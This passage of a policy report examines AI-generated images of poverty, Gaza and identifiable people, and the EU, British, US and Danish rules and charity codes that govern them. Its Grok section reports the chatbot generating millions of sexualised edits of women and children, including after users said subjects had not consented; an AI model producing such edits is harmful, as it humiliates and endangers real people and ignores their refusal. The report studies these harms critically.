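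Researchers who tested image models found that they often added a white helper when the prompt didn't specify anyone's race. The caption about the volunteer suggests a different cause, because the seller named the race of both the helper and the children. If the caption resembles the prompt, the seller probably asked for a white saviour image. Better defaults wouldn't have prevented it, because the model would have been following instructions.

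Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, said responsibility lay with the people who use such pictures. Freepik's users make the images and can receive a fee when a customer licenses one. Abela said the company had tried to make its pictures of lawyers and chief executives more diverse, but that if customers worldwide wanted images a certain way, there was "absolutely nothing that anyone can do".

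Abela has a point about demand, since sellers have little reason to keep uploading pictures that nobody buys. But his own example shows that a library can influence what it sells. If Freepik can change which pictures of lawyers its customers see, it can do the same with pictures of refugees, by moving the worst ones down the search results or refusing to accept them.

Adobe's terms prohibit contributors from submitting images made from prompts that contain other artists' names. According to Digital Trends, the company removed AI images that imitated the landscape photographer Ansel Adams after his estate complained in public. The estate said it had already contacted Adobe several times. This rule is easier to apply than one about stereotypes, which requires someone to judge whether a picture is demeaning. It is also clear who would complain if the rule were broken, whereas the families whom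 "Asian children swim in a river full of waste" supposedly represents have no obvious representative to complain for them.

Charities and newspapers sometimes need pictures of poverty, so a stock library that banned them all would go too far. A narrower rule could ban captions that advertise the race of the person helping and the people helped, or pictures that present a generic scene as "war in Africa".

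It is hard to tell how many stock images are synthetic. PetaPixel found that a Freepik search for "poverty" returned only AI images, but search results change and may depend on the settings. The photographer Robert Kneschke estimated that contributors had uploaded 300 million AI images to Adobe Stock in three years, as many as photographers had uploaded in twenty. Adobe has disputed his numbers and denied reports that nearly half of its collection was AI-generated.

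Nobody has published sales figures for stock libraries' AI-generated pictures of poverty. Benest says it is unclear how much charities use these images, though he is certain that more charities are generating their own. The libraries label the pictures as AI-generated, so buyers know, but people who see the finished appeal may not.

### Synthetic pictures of children in Gaza

Kirschner (2023) reported in *AI-generated Adobe stock images depicting the Israel and Palestine conflict* that in November 2023 Adobe was also selling AI-generated images of the ongoing war between Israel and Hamas. An invented picture of a named war is riskier than one of poverty in general, because readers may take it as evidence about particular events.

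A few months later, synthetic pictures of children sleeping in mud spread on TikTok, Instagram and X, often with a Palestinian flag or a comment placing them in Gaza. The German broadcaster DW examined three of them in its *Fact check* (2024). The best known, viewed millions of times, showed two boys in identical pyjamas under a turquoise blanket. The posts DW saw didn't clearly say that the picture was AI-generated. Similar images also appeared on news sites, including a regional one in Germany. DW couldn't identify who had made them.

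The people who shared the pictures could say that the pictures reflected real conditions. The UN estimated that the war had displaced 85% of Gaza's population, and a Save the Children director in Rafah described families in makeshift shelters without enough toilets or clean water. But the synthetic pictures are hard to justify, because journalists and residents were already documenting these conditions. Learning that the two boys didn't exist also gave people a reason to doubt photographs of real children.

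DW identified the pictures partly by looking for mistakes, such as feet with four toes. In the third picture, one girl seemed to have no legs. DW acknowledged that this could have been true after months of bombing, but concluded that it was an AI error, partly because the patterns on the fabric were blurred. An ordinary viewer who has learned to treat missing limbs as a sign of AI might call a real photograph of a child who has lost her legs fake. Strangers reasoned in much the same way when they decided that Saeed Ismail was AI-generated because of the odd words on his blanket.

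Some synthetic pictures of Gaza depict real people. In May 2025 an Israeli airstrike killed nine children of a paediatrician in Gaza. An AI image then circulated on Facebook and elsewhere, showing her with all nine, posed as if for a family portrait in front of her clinic. Jumbert notes that it was easier to share than any picture of the aftermath. It was presumably a tribute, and it gave viewers a gentler way to think about the dead than a photograph of their bodies. But people who knew the story could identify the doctor and her children even if the faces didn't resemble theirs. A bereaved mother might find such a picture comforting or unbearable, so a user who makes one should ask her or her family before sharing it.

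In November 2026 someone used an AI-generated image to deny that children were suffering in Gaza, where heavy rain had flooded thousands of tents early that month. Driver's *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship* describes the image, which showed a film crew around a flooded tent. Social media users presented it as proof that the media were staging the scene. The picture could easily pass a check for pitying or stereotyped images, because it was meant to make real families look like actors. A model would have to notice that the user wanted a photorealistic picture of a real, recent event, and that viewers would probably take it as evidence.

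## Reported harm to identifiable people

A real person can give or refuse permission to be depicted, and relatives can at least say what a dead person would have wanted. In the best-known cases since 2024, nobody asked the people depicted or their relatives, and the developers acted only after the pictures or chatbots caused a scandal.

### Grok's edits of photographs of women and children

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on the social network X, xAI's sister company. From spring 2025, users could publicly ask that account to edit a picture. In July, xAI installed an image model that preserved the original person's face more faithfully, and just before Christmas it made editing other users' pictures easier, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance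 with PIPEDA* (2026). Within days, people were using Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs.

Requests jumped after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the New York Times. The article includes the reporters' own estimate of how many were sexualised and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) give two more estimates, the second by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

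| Estimate by | Period | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (41% of the total) |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | About 3 million sexualised images (65%), including 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
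| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images the Grok account posted | About 6,700 undressed or sexually suggestive images an hour |

The estimates measure different things. CCDH included men and counted swimwear as sexualised, while the 2% in the AI Forensics sample covers young people however they were dressed. CCDH's figure for children is based on 101 images in its sample, so the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 due to sampling error alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes "at least 23,000", which presents the estimate as a minimum.

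The counts could not show who had consented, and Musk's bikini picture would qualify as sexualised under CCDH's definition. Even if nine in ten of the 1.8 million images showed invented women or women who had agreed, the remaining 180,000 would be about four times the 43,000 videos that one of the largest sexual deepfake forums hosted at its peak in 2023.

Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. "I didn't give you my permission", one of them wrote on 5 January, demanding that Grok delete the picture. One child had taken a selfie before school, and Grok altered it to show her in a bikini, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

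### What xAI changed, and where the cases stand

On 8 January X began letting only paying users request images from the Grok account, which greatly reduced the number of pictures but gave the people in them no more say. About a week later it said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's separate app and website still allowed sexual content. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on 14 January it had extended its measures to both, which could also be true if the measures didn't work.

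X also told the commissioner that violations had fallen by about half. The commissioner responded in the report that the original total was unknown, so the remaining number was also unknown, and that xAI had supplied no figures for its app and website. Both companies had assessed the privacy risks of Grok's image tools before the scandal, and xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk.

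Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok in January. By early December 2026, the main official cases stood as follows:

- **Canada.** In June the commissioner found that X and xAI had broken privacy law and recommended suspending the image generator. The companies disagreed and kept it running, but promised quarterly reports and outside audits. The commissioner had not accepted the complaint as resolved when the report came out, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has since called for the power to fine companies and order changes.
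- **Britain.** The media regulator opened a case against X in January. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and had made no finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The data protection regulator is investigating X and xAI separately, as Ofcom explains.
- **United States.** Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November. They allege that executives removed safeguards to win users for Grok, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did not immediately comment.
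- **European Union.** The European Commission had not finished its investigation when a new EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first days of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another rule when it has yet to enforce the existing ones.

The problem seems to have continued after xAI's promises. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such pictures were still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, says Grok kept making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. It doesn't date those tests, so xAI may have fixed the fault since, though the two American states allege that it hasn't.

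### Chatbots of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey

In October 2024 the Telegraph newspaper found chatbots of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, on Character.AI, where users create characters for people to talk to. Molly took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online. Two teenagers murdered Brianna, who was 16, in 2023.

One bot posed as Molly Russell and claimed to be an authority on the challenges she had faced. Another posed as Brianna Ghey and presented itself as a guide for transgender teenagers, according to IBTimes UK's *Digital Clones Of Deceased Teenagers Molly Russell And Brianna Ghey*. Newsio's *‘A gut punch’* (2024) reported that users had also made a bot of Brianna's mother, Esther Ghey, who is alive.

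The head of the foundation set up in Molly's memory called the bots "sickening" and said they would cause more heartache to everyone who had loved her. Esther Ghey said they were another example of how "manipulative and dangerous" the online world could be. The bots also endangered the people using them. A struggling teenager who took advice from "Molly" would have received invented testimony about suicide, attributed to a dead girl who could not correct it.

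Character.AI deleted the bots after others alerted it, according to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*. Its terms already banned impersonation, and the company said it looked for violations with automated tools and user reports. Neither method had caught the bots, although they used two names well known from British news and a simple search might have found them. Fortune reported in March 2025 that the platform had again hosted chatbots based on dead young people.

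### Martin Luther King and Robin Williams in Sora

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making realistic videos, in autumn 2025. It reached a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). Living users recorded themselves from several angles and then decided whether others could put them in videos. Dead public figures had no such protection, and users soon made videos of Martin Luther King stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and saying racist things, as WYSU's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reported.

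Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI-generated videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, and said it was "NOT what he'd want". Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice wrote "Please stop". One video showed King wrestling Malcolm X. According to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz asked why developers didn't show the care they would want for their own families.

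About three weeks after the launch, OpenAI blocked videos of King at his estate's request. It said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control, and it invited other estates to make the same request. *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that all other famous dead people could still be depicted until someone complained.

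OpenAI had a reason to treat the dead differently. A history teacher can't get King's permission to recreate a speech, and if every picture of a dead person needed a relative's approval, descendants could control how people discuss the past. But OpenAI changed only whom users could depict. Blocking King stopped the teacher as well as the people making racist jokes, and users could presumably still depict Robin Williams robbing the same grocery store. A rule against degrading scenes would have addressed the families' complaint more directly, although someone would have had to decide what counts as degrading.

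### Two police officers killed near Middlesbrough

On 22 August 2026 a car travelling the wrong way down a dual carriageway hit a police vehicle near Middlesbrough, in the north of England, and killed the officers Tom Clough and Matthew Blades. By the following Monday, people were sharing tributes to them on social media that used portraits of two other men.

Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) reports that the local police force confirmed to the fact-checkers that the portraits were AI-generated and didn't show the officers. It also reports that an invisible watermark indicated the graphic was made with OpenAI's tools. The article quotes no reaction to the portraits from either family and mentions no change by OpenAI.

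Whoever made the graphic may have meant well. It presented the portraits as Clough and Blades, so it depicted identifiable people even though nobody could have recognised the officers from these faces. It also replaced their faces with strangers' faces while the police were releasing real photographs. Full Fact could trace the graphic through the watermark, but only after people had shared it. A model that receives such a request could ask for a real photograph or draw a tribute without faces.

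### Who is missing from these reports

The published accounts of these cases don't identify anyone who is homeless, disabled or displaced. The closest examples come from Gaza, where someone made a family portrait of a bereaved doctor, and strangers insisted that Saeed Ismail was AI-generated.

This is poor evidence that such people are safe from altered pictures. The cases above became known because Grok posted its edits in public, a newspaper looked for them, a famous man's estate complained, or a police force answered a fact-checker. None of that happens if an office worker edits the homeless man's photo and sends it to a group chat. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it could not reliably count the harmful deepfakes people generated on its separate app and website.

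Vulnerability makes the harm worse by making pictures harder to find and report. The woman who told Grok to delete her picture was on X and could see it. The homeless man may not have a phone, and if he hears about the picture, he may not know who made it or which company to write to. X told the commissioner that reports from users in Canada had led it to remove 126 posts by 6 March. Such a system helps only people who find the picture and know how to report it. Even reporting may not be enough, since Oregon and Virginia cite a finding that almost 30% of the images of children in CCDH's study were still available on X a week or more after someone flagged them.

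Money also affects who can object to a depiction. King's estate is a company and could negotiate a joint statement with OpenAI. A homeless man can't pay a lawyer to send a letter, and a refugee waiting for an asylum decision may be afraid to start a dispute.

Some people are also in danger if a picture shows where they are. An edit that changes a woman's clothes may leave the street behind her recognisable to a violent former partner. The homeless man faces a more ordinary risk, that a shopkeeper who has let him sleep in the doorway may move him on after seeing a picture of him begging there.

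### Why name lists and opt-outs miss private people

A developer can protect a celebrity by blocking requests that contain the celebrity's name, or by comparing faces in uploaded pictures with known photographs. Blocking names doesn't protect the homeless man, because users don't know his name and so don't type it. A developer also couldn't easily have put Clough and Blades on a list in advance, since most people hadn't heard of them before they died.

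Developers could extend face matching to private people only by collecting pictures of their faces. A woman hiding from a violent husband would have to give her picture to a technology company to stop others from editing pictures of her. A leak of that collection would be worse for her than most of the edits that face matching prevented.

To opt out, someone must know that the system exists, find out what it has made, and prove their right to object. Hoodline (2025) relays the criticism that opt-outs leave individuals and estates to police AI platforms themselves. PC Gamer asked who gets protection from "synthetic resurrection". A dead person's protection depends largely on whether they left anyone with the time and standing to complain. A man who dies in a shelter may leave no estate and no relative the shelter can find.

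Sora's rule for living users was better because it protected people who had never heard of the app. A developer can also restrict the kind of edit instead of listing the people to protect. X's later promise about revealing clothing did this and applied to every real person, but it covered only sexualised pictures. A filter that detects bare skin will not block a picture of the homeless man made thinner and holding a cardboard sign.

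### Good reasons to depict a real person

A rule that blocked every edit of a real person would stop a lot of harmless and valuable work. A family might ask a model to repair a tear in the only photograph of a grandmother who fled a war. They need the model to preserve her face accurately. xAI improved this ability in July 2025, and it made Grok's abusive edits more convincing. The main risk for the family is that the model will invent what the tear destroyed. The model should tell them which parts are guesswork, because the repaired picture may become the one her great-grandchildren know.

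A survivor of childhood abuse might upload a photo of herself at eight and ask for an illustration for her memoir, showing the girl alone on the stairs listening to her parents fight. A model that refused because the request mentions a child and abuse would stop her from telling her own story. The photo doesn't prove that she is the girl in it, but the drawing would do little harm if she weren't. A sexualised picture of the child would be unacceptable whoever asked for it. Her parents are identifiable too. A scene in which her father hits someone amounts to accusing a real man, which may be a reason to leave out his face but not to refuse the request.

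Satire usually has a powerful target. Suppose a cartoonist asks for a picture of a finance minister on the pavement with a cardboard sign, after the minister has cut housing benefit. The minister chose public life and can respond through a press office. A homeless man has no public role and no such way to respond, so showing him with the same sign would mock him for being poor. OpenAI's free-speech argument is much stronger for the picture of the minister.

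When a journalist wants to hide a source's face, the edit makes a real person harder to identify. Doubts about consent should count for less, because refusing could expose the source. Visible masking is safer than a realistic replacement face, which could resemble someone else and which readers might mistake for the source's own. The model can also point out other details that would identify the source, such as a tattoo, a school badge or the view from a window.

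### What a model can verify about consent

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they had no process for checking whether the people in the pictures had consented, and argued that responsibility lay mainly with users. The commissioner rejected the argument because the companies had built the tool and ran it as a business. The commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a social network or a free chatbot, but concluded that in that case the companies should have prevented the sexualised images altogether.

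The report notes that some people might agree to such pictures of themselves, which indirectly acknowledges that they lose something if a model always declines. But a model cannot distinguish true claims of consent from false ones, and accepting a false one would let a stranger humiliate someone in front of millions.

Sora's recording can give a developer good evidence that a user is the person whose likeness the app will use. It doesn't protect anyone else in the video, and it can't show that a person agreed freely. The office worker could offer the homeless man ten pounds to record himself, and he might accept because he hadn't eaten. A signed form is weaker evidence, since a model can't contact the supposed signer and other models can generate a convincing form. If the person depicted is dead, relatives may disagree, and a model has no way to verify whether the daughter who wants the picture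 speaks for her brother.

For most edits, a model can judge consent only from the user's word and the contents of the request. The user's word is often enough when a mistake would do little damage, as with a repaired wedding photo. If the user says the person has not agreed, the model should accept that without checking and act accordingly, which Grok reportedly did not do. The photo and the user's wording can also suggest whether the person agreed. If the homeless man is asleep in the photo, he didn't pose for it, and if the user calls him "the guy outside our office", they probably don't know his name.

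## Laws, charity codes and developers' rules

The user who uploads the homeless man's photo has legal obligations whatever they tell the model about his consent, and so does the company that runs the model. Most of these obligations protect identifiable people from exposure or viewers from deception. Hardly any of them cover how a picture portrays a group, so a fundraiser can follow every law on synthetic images and still publish a demeaning picture of a hungry child.

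### Whether an invented child is a deep fake

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to tell viewers when they use a deep fake. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear genuine or accurate.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July, interpret the definition much more broadly than its ordinary reading, under which an invented child isn't an existing person. It is enough that the person "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", and the word "persons" includes realistic AI-generated personas. The Commission excludes only subjects that could mislead nobody, such as dragons and elephants driving cars. The elephant doctor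 that Alenichev and colleagues got from an image model would presumably need no label, but a realistic white volunteer in its place would.

The Commission reasons that a realistic invented person can deceive people as effectively as a copy of a real one. That is true, but almost everything in a photorealistic picture could plausibly exist, so the word "existing" excludes very little on this reading. While the guidelines were still a draft, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted how broad the interpretation was. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could adopt a narrower reading.

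A picture of an invented person in a real camp would probably count under either reading, because the definition also lists places. If the fundraiser asks for a girl standing in Zaatari and the model draws the camp recognisably, the picture resembles an existing place even if the girl resembles no real person. The resemblance has to be "appreciable", which the Commission takes to mean a high level of similarity, including recognisable features. A picture of a girl among generic tents would count only under the broad reading.

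To count as a deep fake, the picture must also seem authentic to someone. The Commission says this depends on who will foreseeably see the picture and what they expect, not on the user's intentions, so a fundraiser who never meant to fool anyone may still have made a deep fake. If the audience includes children or older people who know little about AI, it may be enough that the picture would fool them. Photorealism makes a picture more likely to be a deep fake but isn't decisive. The Commission lists a cartoon of a historical event as an example of something that is not a deep fake, so a charcoal sketch of the hungry child would very probably need no label.

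Small edits don't turn a photograph into a deep fake. The Commission's examples include adjusting the lighting, correcting the colour, removing a passer-by and, in product adverts, extending the background. But it warns that substantial changes to the background of a journalistic picture may affect whether people see it as authentic. A charity's portrait of a woman in a camp is much closer to journalism than to a product advert, so if a designer widens it and the model adds rubbish and more tents, the charity should assume that it has to label the result.

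### Who has to disclose, and since when

The Act requires the provider, the company that offers the AI system, to build in provenance marking that software can read. The deployer, whoever uses the system professionally, must add disclosure that people can see. A charity can't rely on the provider's hidden watermark and must show its own label by the time someone first sees the picture. In a video, a label at the start isn't enough if viewers are likely to join later.

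The European Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 that explains how to do this. The Commission says the code includes an optional EU icon in three versions. Organisations that don't sign the code can still comply, but they have to show regulators that their own method works.

The dates have confused charities:

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force, but most of its duties did not yet apply |
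| 2 August 2026 | Deployers had to disclose deep fakes, and providers of new systems had to mark their output |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of systems already on the market had to mark their output too |

An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave older systems the extra four months but did not give charities more time to disclose.

In March 2026 Bracegirdle told fundraisers that the Act "requires disclosure whenever AI-generated images are used" and that this was "already in force". The Act was in force, but the duty to disclose didn't apply for another five months, and it doesn't cover cartoons or obvious fantasies. Bracegirdle also wrote that the duty applied to any charity with donors or service users in the EU. The test is whether the charity foresees people in the EU seeing the picture. A British charity that publishes an appeal on its public website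 meets that test even if all its donors live in Britain, while one that mails a printed appeal only to British homes doesn't.

Since August, her practical advice has been mostly right, because a charity that publishes a new photorealistic picture on the open web generally has to label it. Her company's survey found that 94% of charity professionals were unaware of or unclear about their legal obligations on AI images.

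The duty has several gaps that matter for charity pictures. Nobody has to label a deep fake generated before 2 August 2026, so Plan International's 2023 film can stay online as it is. The Commission's wording covers pictures according to when they were generated, not when they were published, so a fundraiser could apparently make a picture of a hungry child in July 2026 and print it without a label that winter. But an organisation that first publishes an older text after the deadline must label it unless an exception applies. The Commission still encourages people to label older deep fakes.

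The labelling duty may not cover stock pictures either. According to the Commission, an organisation that only passes on content made by others, with no authority over how they used the AI, is not a deployer. A charity that licenses a finished picture from Adobe Stock seems to fit this description. The seller probably is a deployer, and the Commission expects deployers to take proportionate steps, such as contract terms, so that the label reaches the final audience. But if the label is lost before then, the charity may have broken no rule. The same applies to a charity that hires an advertising agency and takes no part in deciding whether or how to use AI. The fundraiser might therefore have to label a picture they had generated with care but not a worse one bought for £60, which would be an odd result.

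The disclosure duty in Article 50 doesn't cover private use. An office worker who edits a homeless man's photo to amuse colleagues isn't acting professionally, so they don't have to disclose anything.

Organisations that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises the limit is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. Anyone can complain to the authorities, so a refugee organisation could report an unlabelled picture of an invented refugee. It couldn't use this procedure against a labelled picture that demeans refugees, because the duty is only to tell viewers that AI made the picture.

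### What the Act requires of a written story

The newsletter editor's story about a woman who fled Sudan can't be a deep fake, because the definition doesn't include text. A separate rule requires disclosure of AI-generated text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's list of such matters includes fundamental rights and public security, so a story about fleeing a war could easily qualify. A novel or a message to a small private group wouldn't.

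The editor may be exempt if a person has reviewed the text and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission requires the review to include at least a check of the facts, so a quick check of the grammar isn't enough. If the woman in the story is invented, the editor can check the dates of the war but not the details of her life. An editor who publishes her story as true has hardly met the condition, though a charity might argue otherwise.

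Even with a label, readers couldn't tell whether the woman exists, because "Written with AI" could also describe a real refugee's account that a model translated or shortened. The rule doesn't cover invented testimony that a human fundraiser wrote without AI. Readers depend on the charity's honesty and the ordinary rules against misleading donors to learn that she is fictional.

### Bans on intimate images

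The same 2026 amendment added two bans to the AI Act, and both took effect on 2 December. One covers AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, so it applies whether the child depicted is real or invented.

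A developer breaks the bans if it offers a system designed for such material, or if it hasn't installed reasonable safeguards in a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material. The safeguards the regulation lists include refusal training and filters on prompts and outputs. Unlike the duty to label, the bans apply before anyone publishes a picture, so they directly affect what a model should refuse.

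The first ban is narrower than readers might expect from the public outcry over Grok. The regulation excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". Many of Grok's edits put women in bikinis, and such pictures would often fall outside the ban, however humiliating. X's later promise not to show real people in revealing clothing goes further than the ban.

The regulation requires the person depicted to agree freely, specifically and explicitly to the particular picture. A developer that wants to offer a system for making intimate images must provide a reliable way to collect and prove that consent, so the user's word isn't enough. EU lawmakers have thus settled the problem of consent that a model can't verify for this one kind of picture.

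British law punishes people who make or share intimate images of others without consent. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, sharing such an image is a crime in England and Wales even if the image is synthetic. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone else to, and the government brought it into force in early 2026, after the Grok scandal. These offences also cover pictures of people in their underwear, including some that the EU ban doesn't cover.

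The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, adopted in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's summary, describes the offence as requiring a motive to cause harm, but when the person depicted is an adult, the statute also covers publication that causes harm without that motive. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and had until May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. The Act does not require developers to make their models refuse to generate such images.

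None of these laws would stop someone from making the homeless man look thinner in a picture and giving him a cardboard sign. Lawmakers acted first on sexual images because the harm was obvious and the category was fairly easy to define. A rule against degrading pictures of clothed people would be much harder to write.

### Denmark's bill and the right to one's own face

Denmark is trying to give everyone a right over realistic digital copies of their face, voice and body, which would cover clothed pictures too. The government has missed several planned starting dates. Lindahl gives the first as 31 March 2026. In June, IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU intellectual property service, described a draft that was due to take effect on 1 July. The government introduced a new bill only on 8 October, and The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reported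 that it still needed parliament's approval. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the New Year. Someone had turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her consent.

The earlier draft required consent from the person imitated, and its protection lasted for 50 years after their death, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Protection after death would fill a gap in EU data protection law, which covers only living people. Relatives of Molly Russell, for example, could have objected to a realistic copy of her voice or face, though the draft might not have covered a chatbot that only wrote text in her name. The draft also explicitly protected foreign nationals, so a refugee would have had the same right as a Dane.

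Such a right would help the homeless man if someone posted the edited photo. He could report it as illegal content, and the platform would have to deal with the report under the EU's existing rules. But the right concerns sharing, so making the picture would not break any Danish rule. He would also have to find out that the picture existed before he could report it.

The homeless man might also lose to someone making a political point. The new bill allows satire, parody and social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). This exception rightly protects a cartoonist who draws a finance minister holding a begging sign. But a campaigner could put the same sign in the homeless man's hands to attack the government's housing policy, and call that social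 criticism. The bill's published exceptions don't obviously distinguish between the two pictures.

In March 2026 Cyprus's parliament passed a law creating a right against deep fakes that imitate a person's physical characteristics, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. The law borrows the AI Act's definition of a deep fake. If a court accepts the Commission's broad reading of that definition, depictions of invented people will also count as deep fakes in Cyprus. But an invented person can't exercise the right, and nothing suggests that a group could exercise it for her.

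Older laws also apply to pictures of real people, even when the pictures are labelled. The Commission reminds users that a deep fake of an identifiable living person involves personal data, so an organisation needs a legal basis for making it. It adds that many countries protect people's images in other ways.

### What charity bodies ask for

The Fundraising Regulator oversees charity fundraising in Britain through a code of practice. Its *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, published in 2025, advises charities to tell donors more when the risk of misleading them is greater. It recommends that charities publish a policy on their use of AI, particularly where donors could mistake generated content for "real situations or people". A photorealistic child in an appeal is an obvious example.

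The regulator says the published policy is sometimes enough on its own, but at other times a charity should explain a specific use. EU law is less flexible, and a notice elsewhere on the website doesn't count. A British charity that posts a photorealistic appeal online could therefore satisfy its own regulator and still break the AI Act. Labelling the picture itself would be safest.

The guidance makes charities responsible for everything they publish, including work by outside agencies. That partly closes the gap that the AI Act leaves for commissioned and stock pictures. Someone must also check AI content for accuracy, fairness and legality before the charity uses it, and keep a record where the risk justifies one. The regulator warns about hidden biases that lead to discriminatory or prejudiced output, so one could read the guidance as requiring charities to look for stereotypes. But it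 doesn't explain what would make a picture of a poor family unfair, or suggest asking poor families.

The regulator advises charities not to put information that isn't already public into publicly available AI tools. The newsletter editor would go against this advice by pasting a refugee client's case notes into an ordinary chatbot, even if the model then anonymised the client perfectly.

In September 2026 the regulator addressed the consultants, researchers and companies that advise charities. Its director of policy, Winyard, warned in *Support and advice for fundraisers should reflect our AI guidance* that advice which doesn't refer to the guidance may be incomplete or even incompatible with the code. In a March article, for example, Bracegirdle told charities that the code already prohibited misleading portrayals of the people they help, and guessed that this would extend to unlabelled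 AI images. The regulator had by then published guidance on that question, which the article didn't mention. Winyard also said that the regulator takes no position on particular uses of AI as long as they comply, so it is unlikely to rule on whether synthetic children belong in appeals.

Bond and Fairpicture take positions, though charities are free to ignore them. Bond published five recommendations in March 2026. It wants each organisation to have a public policy on AI images and to train its staff in decisions about skin tone, clothing and setting. It also advises moving away from photorealism and showing more than children, poverty and crisis. Its most ambitious recommendation is co-creation, in which the people depicted help write the prompts, review the results and approve the final picture. This would give a group more say than any of the laws do.

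Fairpicture, a company that supplies NGOs with photographs by local photographers, is stricter. In the summary of its white paper, *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI*, it rejects privacy as a justification for synthetic images of suffering, arguing that replacing people with stereotypes erases their consent and agency. Bond accepts that AI images can make ethical sense when a photoshoot might harm survivors of abuse or conflict. Bond has the stronger argument, because Fairpicture, like Bracegirdle, treats stereotyping as if it cancelled the gain in privacy.

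Fairpicture's alternatives are still useful. It suggests commissioning local creators, asking people again for consent to use existing pictures, and using maps, diagrams or charts without people in them. A chart of food prices in Darfur carries no risk of exposing or demeaning anyone. Fairpicture sells some of what it recommends, but maps and charts don't require its services.

The charity bodies disagree about when to use synthetic people at all, as Plan International's later guidance against depicting individual children also shows. They agree much more closely on disclosure. A model helping a British charity with an appeal can safely suggest a label, but it would be wrong to say that the sector forbids synthetic children.

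### What developers' policies cover

Developers, unlike charities and lawmakers, can make a model refuse a request, and their usage policies show what they have decided to forbid. They revise these policies often, so clauses from 2024 and 2025 may have changed.

Developers' rules on depicting real people usually concern consent, deception or sexual content. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred people from using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what was authentic. That closely fits the edit of the homeless man. Google's policy of December 2024 barred users from impersonating anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive. xAI's policy of January 2025 prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and violations of their privacy. That policy was in place throughout the Grok scandal, so a written rule wasn't enough without a model or filter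 to enforce it.

All these companies prohibited sexual content involving children. That rule is essential, but it doesn't cover requests to depict a clothed child who is hungry, crying or alone.

Two developers' rules came close to addressing invented witnesses. Google forbade users to claim that AI-generated content was created solely by a human, if they did so to deceive. A fundraiser who credited an AI-generated image of a hungry child to a photographer would break this rule, though one who only left off the AI label might not. Anthropic, whose models mainly produce text, had a usage policy that banned fake personas that mislead people about where content comes from. This ban would seem to cover an invented refugee presented as the author of a real testimonial, but it wouldn't cover a narrator in a novel.

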